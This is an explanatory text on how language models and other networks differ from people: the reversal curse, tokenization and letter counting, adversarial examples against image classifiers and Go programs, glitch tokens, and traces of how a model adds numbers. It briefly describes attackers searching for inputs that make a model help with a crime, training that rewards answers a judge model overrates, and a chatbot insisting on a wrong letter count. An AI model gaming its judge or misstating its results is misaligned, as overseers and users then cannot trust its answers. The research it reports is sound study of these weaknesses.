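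People can also recall an experience later. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect the reversal curse with an old finding about rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. They had learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to learn this way, and that animals do so partly through episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Someone who remembers reading the sentence about Tereshkova can go over it again and draw a new conclusion.

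To test the idea, they gave a model a retrieval system that put the relevant training example back in the model's context. The model then did better on reversals and on several related problems. The retrieval system was an "oracle" that always found a relevant example, so the experiment shows the value of having the right memory but not how to find it. For reversal, the search may be the easier part, because an ordinary text search for "first woman in space" will find the sentence whether the phrase comes at the beginning or the end.

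It therefore matters what we compare. An experiment on people tests their slow learning, episodic memory and deliberate thought together. Berglund and colleagues tested what a parameter update does by itself, and the same test would be hard to run on a healthy adult. Much of the difference disappears if we instead compare a person with a model that can think before answering or search its documents. The person and the model may even use similar methods. Asked which letter comes before Q, many people start at M or N and recite forwards until they reach it.

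Berglund and colleagues know of no effect of order in human recall as stark as the one they found in language models, which, when tested in the reverse direction, were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. People are slow at reciting the alphabet backwards, but they can do it without guessing. The reversal curse is good evidence that training stores facts differently from human memory, but much weaker evidence about how a current assistant will behave when it can reason before answering.

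### Rules that a model knows from one side only

Berglund and colleagues' third experiment is the most relevant to alignment, because it used instructions instead of facts. They trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, such as replying "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favourite childhood book. One set had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other gave the same kind of instruction as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The models followed the first kind more than 80% of the time and the second less than 7% of the time, which was probably no better than chance, even though their training included 1,000 examples of such instructions being followed.

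Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant on a written policy that says, "Advise the user to call an ambulance if they report crushing chest pain." The policy puts the action before the situation, but in use the situation comes first. A model trained only on the document could recite the policy and still not follow it. Llama-1 is an old model, and developers normally also train on examples of the desired behaviour, which put the situation first. The risk is greatest for rules that appear in training only as written statements, without examples. Developers can reduce the risk by writing each rule in both orders, or by putting the most important rules in the prompt.

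Safety tests also need to check a rule or fact in more than one direction. A model may correctly list the foods that are dangerous with a certain medicine, yet not mention the medicine when a user asks whether grapefruit is safe. A multiple-choice test could miss this failure. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap between directions disappears when the answer is among the options.

The same applies to removing knowledge from a model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that editing a model's parameters can change its answer to a question in one direction without changing the reverse answer, even in models that read text in both directions. A model edited so that it no longer names the ingredients of a poison may still name the poison when given the ingredients.

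## Tokenization: what language models cannot see in text

The reversal curse comes from the order in which a model learns to predict words. A more famous group of errors comes from tokenization, in which software divides text into tokens before the model receives it. Tokenization is the usual explanation for why even the largest language models, when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", used to answer two instead of three.

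A model could work with single letters instead of tokens, but it would need many more steps. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which has 25 letters but which GPT-4o produces as six tokens. Whole words would also keep the number of steps low, but no list of words could include every new name and misspelling. Tokens are a compromise between letters and whole words. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer words are split into several.

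### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "raw" six times, "berry" four times, "stop" three times and "step" twice. If pairs are equally common, we choose the one that comes first in this list.

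| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + a | 6 | ra w |
| 2 | ra + w | 6 | raw |
| 3 | s + t | 5 | st o p, st e p |
| 4 | b + e | 4 | be r r y |
| 5 | be + r | 4 | ber r y |
| 6 | ber + r | 4 | berr y |
| 7 | berr + y | 4 | berry |

The third merge joins *s* and *t* because "stop" and "step" together contain that pair five times, more than any pair in "berry".

To divide a new word, the software applies the same merges in the same order. "Strawberry" becomes st, raw and berry, although the sample never contained it, while "stray" becomes st, ra and y. GPT-4o's tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, also cuts "strawberry" into st, raw and berry, as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*

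Each unit then gets a number. If the ten letters in the sample are units 1 to 10 and the merged units are 11 to 17, "strawberry" reaches the model as 13, 12, 17. For each number, the model looks up a list of adjustable values, called an embedding, and calculates with those values. The number 17 doesn't indicate that the unit contains five letters, two of them *r*. The model has to learn this as a fact about unit 17, much as it learns that Paris is in France.

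A language model has to learn a word's spelling many times over, because capitals, spaces and punctuation can change how a tokenizer divides the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that involve 22 different GPT-4 tokens.

Exact counting is still possible despite tokenization. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. For *r* in "strawberry", that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A model that had learned how many of each letter every token contains would only need to add those counts.

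### How much tokenization explains

In two large tests of counting, errors mostly did not depend on how a tokenizer divided each word. This suggests that the main problem is not that tokenization hides spelling.

Fu and colleagues asked eight models for the number of each letter in 10,000 words, and counted a word as wrong if the model got any letter wrong. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. Errors correlated much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). When a letter occurred exactly twice, the models did about equally badly whether the two occurrences were in the same token or in different ones. The models seldom reported letters that a word did not contain, so they apparently had trouble counting letters rather than identifying them.

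The benchmark in *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) uses strings of 4 to 10 characters. Seven models, none newer than 2024, had to answer with only a number. They were right 50.3% of the time on average.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% |
| Find where a letter first occurs | 43.6% |
| Find where a letter last occurs | 32.4% |

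Success at counting a given letter correlated at −0.31 with how often the letter occurred and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. But the best predictor of GPT-4o's failures at locating a letter was the length of the token that contained it (correlations of about −0.25), which makes sense if long tokens obscure the order of their letters.

Both research teams conclude that tokenization matters little for counting. But the models received every word in their tests as tokens, so the correlations cannot show how well the same models would count if they received letters. Researchers would have to change the input to measure that.

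In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) gave GPT-4o mini random strings of *a* and *b*. They left some strings undivided and put quotation marks and commas between the letters of others so that each letter became a separate token. The table shows the model's accuracy at counting *a* in strings of 10 to 20 letters.

| | Immediate answer | Written steps |
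|---|---|---|
| Undivided string | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| One token per letter | 50.7% | 96.8% |

Neither separating the letters nor writing out the steps was enough on its own for a model to count accurately. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many counting steps it can do before it answers. Writing down a running total removes that limit, but the total will be wrong if the model can't identify the letters in each token.

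Tokenization can make English words harder for a model than random strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. The models were more accurate on the random strings in 23 of the 25 cases where the difference was statistically significant. Tokenizers cut the English words into pieces averaging 3.2 characters, but the random strings into pieces averaging only 1.9, because few random sequences are common enough to have their own token. One model counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and which its tokenizer cuts into "unde", "cl" and "ared". What we know about people gives no reason to expect more trouble with a familiar word than with a random string.

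Models also fail to use spelling they have learned. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models whose answers were close to random guessing when the correct letter count was one, two or three. Yet simple probes recovered the count from the models' internal activity with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on. The last layers then favoured a default answer, such as "1", over the correct one.

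Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o miscounted the letter *r* in 15.3% of 7,790 words. After further training on *r* in other words, its error rate fell to 0.7%. Its error rate for *m*, which the training did not cover, also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, although its error rate for *a* hardly changed. Memorising how many *r*s each token contains would not have improved its counting of *m*, so the training probably also taught it to use spelling it already knew.

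Finally, models have some difficulty even when tokenization hides nothing. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items separated by a symbol, such as a row of *a*s with commas between them. The typical model lost count beyond about 50 items and the best beyond 627, whereas a person with a pencil could keep counting indefinitely. Extended reasoning did not change the median. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model cannot tie a note such as "40 so far" to one place in a row of identical items. The encoding still had some effect, since one model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

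### What current models can do

Many models now pass the strawberry test, but the question has become too famous to be informative. Rabe and colleagues found that recent chatbots still failed on small variants of it. The larger models in Larni and colleagues' study, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, mostly did well on short strings, and several were nearly perfect at identifying whether a word contains a given letter. But the same models almost always failed to extract the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words, with a best score of 6.75%.

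Written reasoning does not reliably help models with character-level tasks. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it, but with no examples, reasoning helped. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary code for exact work on characters, since it can count letters without error in one line.

This only works if the system recognises when it needs the code. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of ChatGPT's voice mode that spread widely in September 2026. The chatbot said that "seventeen" contains three *e*s, spelled the word aloud correctly, and still insisted on three. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode ran on an older model, which could pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so.

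### Numbers, rare tokens and other languages

Tokenization also affects arithmetic. Some tokenizers divide long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 9876 becomes 987 and 6, and 1234 becomes 123 and 4. Their sum, 11110, becomes 111 and 10. These groups don't line up, because the answer's first group starts at the ten-thousands and the other two numbers' first groups start at the thousands. Commas fix this by keeping the last three digits of each number together, as in 9,876 + 1,234 = 11,110. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that adding commas made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 considerably more accurate at addition. Without commas, the errors were concentrated in sums where the answer had more digits than the numbers added. Commas also help people, but someone who can add 9,876 and 1,234 can add them without commas too.

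Rare tokens cause stranger failures. Developers may build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection but nearly absent from the second gets a token that rarely appears in training, so its embedding barely changes. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such tokens in OpenAI's models. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent contributor to a Reddit forum. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat it, the model output "distribute". Others produced evasions or insults. Sander Land and Max Bartolo later developed a way to find poorly trained tokens from a model's parameters and showed that they occur in many models.

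A person can copy an unfamiliar name letter by letter, but a model that receives the whole name as one token has no letters to copy. Its response depends on the token's embedding values, which training barely changed. This is one of the clearest cases of alien behaviour in language models, because experience with people would not help anyone predict which harmless username will make a model respond with an insult.

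The number of tokens needed for the same text also differs between languages. Fu and colleagues give the example of "The sun is brilliant", which has 20 characters and takes four GPT-3 tokens. The Spanish version, "El sol es brillante", has 19 characters but takes five. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies usually charge by the token, and models can process only a limited number at once, so speakers of languages that need more tokens pay more and can submit only shorter documents.

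A language's share of the training text does not fully explain how many of its characters fit into a token. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) measured characters per token in translations of the same 11 essays and found no significant correlation with how common each language is on the web.

### Models that work on bytes

Computers store each unaccented English letter as one byte, a number from 0 to 255, so a model that receives bytes receives the spelling. But splitting text into bytes produces a longer sequence than splitting it into tokens. A transformer compares each position in the sequence with the others, so a sequence four times as long requires about 16 times as many comparisons.

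*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes designs that reduce this extra computation by grouping bytes inside the model. The simplest designs use groups of a fixed size, which often split words awkwardly. The Byte Latent Transformer, from Meta, starts a new group where a small separate model cannot easily predict the next byte. After "strawb", for example, the rest of the word is easy to predict and can stay in the same group. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries as part of its ordinary training.

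The model in *Byte Language Models* (2026) keeps every byte separate throughout the network. Bolmo, which *SOMBRERO* (2026) describes, is converted from a finished token-based model, which saves developers the cost of training from scratch.

Spelling improves most clearly when a model reads bytes instead of tokens. In its developers' tests, the Byte Latent Transformer spelled words out almost perfectly, while a token-based Llama 3 nearly always failed. A byte-level model also has no large vocabulary in which a username could have its own token but rarely appear in training. Processing text still costs more in some languages than in others, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each character of Hindi and many other languages, compared with one for an English letter. Access to letters also doesn't guarantee that a model can use them well.

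Rabe and colleagues show this with a milder change, keeping the tokens but adding information about each token's letters to its embedding. They trained a model with about 800 million parameters with and without this information, using the same text in the same order, so the embeddings were the only difference. The added information raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, but both versions scored zero at writing words backwards. Models this small are bad at many things, so the improvement is more informative than the absolute scores.

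This experiment also bears on the two opposed predictions about training on human data. Changing the network's input removed some of the errors even though the human text was identical. As with the reversal curse, those errors came from how the model learns, not from what people wrote.

Whether byte-level models are as good overall is harder to judge, because the usual measure can mislead. Researchers often compare models by bits per byte, the average penalty for predicting a text, divided by the text's length in bytes:

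bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

Bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), depends partly on the tokenizer. An untrained model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. An untrained model that treats 65,536 tokens as equally likely, with an average length of four bytes, scores log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. The second model appears twice as good, though neither has learned anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) make this criticism in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They also found that, among trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. Comparisons of byte-level and token-based models should therefore include performance on tasks.

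### Letters that people miss

People overlook letters too. In 1976 the psychologist Alice Healy asked readers to mark every *t* in a passage, and they missed it especially often in the word "the". One explanation for this missing-letter effect is that readers recognise a very common word as a whole before processing its letters, which seems much like tokenization.

But people miss letters most often in common words, whereas Fu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a word's frequency and the models' errors (correlations from −0.05 to 0.02). The letters also remain on the page, so a reader who missed one can look again.

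Speech is a closer comparison. Listeners hear words, not sound waves, and most could not say how the sounds of *t* and *d* differ physically. They also need training to divide words into smaller sounds. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues found that Portuguese adults who had never learned to read had great difficulty removing the first sound from a word, while adults who had learned to read late in life could usually do it.

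Someone who hears the question "How many *r*s are in strawberry?" is in much the same position as a model. The sound of the word does not reveal that "berry" has two *r*s, so the listener has to remember the spelling, and may write it down to count. A model can also write the word with its letters separated, which usually makes each letter its own token, and then work through them one at a time.

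That remedy can fail in two ways. The model spells from memory, so it may misspell the word. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) prints a reasoning transcript in which a model spelled "strawberry" as *s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r* and counted nine letters. It then spelled the word correctly, counted ten, and remained unsure which number was right. A person with the question on paper could have checked the spelling there, but the model could only try to remember it again. A model can also spell the word correctly and still miscount, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with "seventeen".

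When a model spells out a word step by step, it therefore relies on what it knows about the spelling, as a listener does when writing down a spoken word, whereas a reader can look at the letters again. This is usually good enough for ordinary words, which a capable model knows how to spell. It is least reliable for an unusual surname or a product code, which the model may never have encountered spelled out.

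### Errors of format and errors of purpose

An error in counting letters is very weak evidence about a model's aims. Engineers chose the input format and can change it, and Conde and colleagues nearly eliminated one such error by training GPT-4o on several thousand words. Their result gives no reason to think the model had been trying to deceive people. Such errors also don't show that the model fails to understand the words, since a person can know what diarrhoea is without being sure how to spell it.

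The practical risk is that users do not know which abilities the assistant lacks. Someone who has watched it summarise a contract accurately will probably trust it to check that every reference number in the contract has 12 characters. A human colleague who could do the first task could also do the second. The assistant may answer just as confidently when it is wrong, and the user has little reason to check.

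Developers can close much of this gap by having assistants use code for tasks that depend on exact characters, even when the user doesn't ask for it. Rare tokens need a different precaution because users can't tell them from other strings. Before release, developers can search a model's vocabulary for poorly trained tokens and remove them or train the model on text that contains them.

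## Adversarial examples: inputs that fool machines but rarely people

Language models miscount letters partly because they never receive them. Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, receive every pixel but can still fail on pictures that people find easy. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, and a leading network of the time labelled a series of them "ostrich". They fooled every network they studied on every image they tried. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

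Random changes do much less damage than calculated ones. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on a separate set of images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

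### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, all by the same small amount ε. Each change pushes the total in the same direction, so

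change in score = ε × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the score for "cat" goes from −4 to 6, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities raises the probability of "cat" from 1.8% to 99.8%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.1.

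Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea to make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, with changes of about one brightness level out of 255. They also found a partial remedy, now known as adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The explanation is incomplete for deep networks, which are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond less linearly when an image changes in the direction of an attack than when it changes in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The explanation also leaves open why a network gives weight to patterns that people ignore.

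### Real patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use these patterns because they help predict the correct label. They defined a feature as any number that can be calculated from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and also robust if it still correlates in the same direction after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a visible tail over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

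To test this, they would take a picture of a dog, for example, change it slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and relabel it "cat". To a person, the resulting collection was full of wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
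|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels switched by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and will fail on ordinary pictures. The correct answers in this experiment must therefore come from the slight alterations, which contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

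*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the quirks of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that both kinds might exist.

This result makes it harder to say whether what a model learns comes from its data or from its learning process. The patterns were in photographs that people had taken and labelled, but the labels recorded people's answers, not what they had looked at to reach them. The learning process used whatever predicted those answers.

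### How far people are affected

People may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find. An attacker normally calculates an adversarial example from a network's parameters, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues instead made images that fooled ten networks at once, since these are more likely to fool other systems. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

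People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same alterations flipped upside down, so a general loss of image quality did not cause the extra mistakes. When neither option was right, as with an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose the attack's target category more often than chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment. The alterations, of up to 32 brightness levels, were visible and may have hidden useful details. People given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made slightly more errors on the altered images (13.5%, compared with 8.9%).

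Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller alterations and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other, and chose the more cat-like version. With alterations of at most two brightness levels, their choices matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images matched it 85.3% of the time. People's answers changed when they were asked about trucks instead of cats, so they were not just picking the sharper picture.

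The effect on people is therefore real but very small. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with enough time may resist these images because the brain has many feedback connections, which the networks lacked. They also raise the possibility that images able to fool unhurried people exist, but attacks on today's networks do not find them.

Other adversarial examples start as meaningless patterns rather than photographs. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), 200 people saw 48 patterns that a network had confidently labeled, including a round golden blob it called a bagel. Asked to choose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

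The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out that a participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in two versions of the test agreed with the network on as many as half the images.

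Dujmović and colleagues then offered more tempting alternatives. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although the network's confidence was more than 99%. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. People can apparently use colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, but this is seldom enough to identify the network's answer.

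### Different images that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples exploit differences that affect a network but not people. Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to anyone. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Model metamers are named after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that look the same.

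To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activity at one layer while it processed a photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced almost the same activity at that layer. All later layers also responded similarly to the photograph and the metamer, so the network put both images in the same category.

If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamer too. They usually recognised metamers for early layers. For the last layers, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for speech-recognition networks and for vision networks trained without category labels. Two of the networks had ranked first and second at predicting activity in the visual system, which is further evidence that a network can fit brain recordings well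 without processing information the way the brain does.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so making a network more like people in one of these respects does not necessarily make it so in the other.

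Metamers that people could not recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too, which means that much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this for convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns across an image. Metamers matched to several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable, but metamers matched to several standard transformers did not.

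These noise-like images show that a network's category "dog" includes images that no person would call a dog. They are better evidence about the network's concepts than about its everyday accuracy, because people are unlikely to photograph one by accident.

### Recent vision models

Recent models are still less consistent with people's errors than people are with one another, but part of the gap comes from how researchers test the models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used a standard collection of distorted pictures on which the average error consistency (κ) between people is 0.43. OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, scored 0.28, and the previous record for a model was 0.31.

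Blurring the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP raised its κ score to 0.37. People had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, which limits how much fine detail they can take in, so the blur made the comparison fairer. It also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. This drop may also have raised the score, since a model much more accurate than people cannot score high on κ. Wolff and colleagues calculate a maximum κ of 0.674 on this test, at an accuracy of 67%.

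Other recent tests also find a gap. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses newer kinds of distortion, reports consistency between 0.15 and 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's errors matched other people's errors better than they matched those of almost any model. But consistency also varies among people, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81 between pairs of the ten observers in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test.

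Elsayed and colleagues fooled networks whose input they had already blurred, so blurring is not a defence against deliberate attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined adversarially trained networks and found that resistance to attacks does not make a model's categories human-like.

### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

KataGo learned Go by self-play and is far stronger than any person, but it has a weakness that an amateur could understand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late, and loses the whole group. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

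Searching more positions did not remove the flaw, since the attacker could still win when KataGo searched up to ten million per move. The attack also worked on five other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A Go expert on the research team learned to use it without a computer and convincingly beat several programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against this version. After another round of defensive training, a new attacker won 56%, even though KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move as in the previous test. The lower win rates suggest the defence made attacks harder to find, but people still handle the same positions easily. A new program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network had the same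 flaw.

Such flaws can arise without learning from people, as in these programs, and despite human labels, as in the image classifiers. Both kinds of system learned from the cases that came up in training. Rings of this sort are probably rare when strong programs play each other, so KataGo had little chance to learn that they can be captured.

### Reliable in ordinary use but not under attack

Language models, too, can respond strongly to strings of text that mean nothing to people. Good average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the human concept its developers had in mind. Suppose a model answers honestly in a million test conversations. It may have learned what people mean by honesty, or something that coincides with honesty in conversations like those. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

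The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the distinction may not always matter. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples but can still be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. A cat classifier needs to match human judgement in enough cases, not in all of them. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with strange motives might be safe in a similar way, provided they behave safely on the dangerous inputs they actually receive.

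This is a good reply when failures are rare and nobody is looking for them, but someone who searches for failures changes which inputs the system receives. If one request in a billion would make a model help with a crime, ordinary users might never send it, while a determined criminal could keep trying variations until one worked. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not indicate that it would lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it. Keeping a model's parameters secret gives only partial protection, because an attack developed on one system often works on another.

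Training can find inputs that fool a model even when no one is attacking it. Developers often train one model to earn high ratings from a second model that judges its answers. This rewards whatever the judge rates highly, which may include answers that people would consider bad. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers could still misjudge these, so developers need to have people check the answers that training produces, especially those the judge rates highest.

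## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A network can give the same answers as people on nearly every ordinary input and still reach them differently. Addition is a good test case because the answers are not in dispute and most people learned much the same written method at school.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers "36+59=" without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

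The estimate can be poor, since any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95 when combined with a last digit of 5. Nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to carrying the 1. People also know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and someone taking a multiple-choice test might well pick out 95 by its size and last digit, but few people would routinely add this way. Even a wrong answer might not show which method was used. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry.

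A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so to make the trace, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. They built it from 30 million features that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the calculation.

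The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features' activity in the real model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, so only the last digit was wrong. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, it predicted 1998.

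Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Numbers on circles and narrow rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right between 77% and 98% of the time. Each model represented a number as a position on a line and on several circles. On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle

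angle = 360° × *a* / *T*,

and the main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100 the sum comes to 342°, the position of 95.

The circle of 100 would be enough if it were precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the smaller circles help distinguish them.

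Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the circles by giving GPT-J, an open model from 2021, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its internal activity for that number with activity reconstructed from the right number's position on the line and circles. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the right number's complete original activity raised it by 8.34, and using an ordinary curve with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' positions.

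Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a simple pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

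These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 implements a narrow rule and also marks a position on the circle of 10. The rules may be more organized than "bag" implies, since *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

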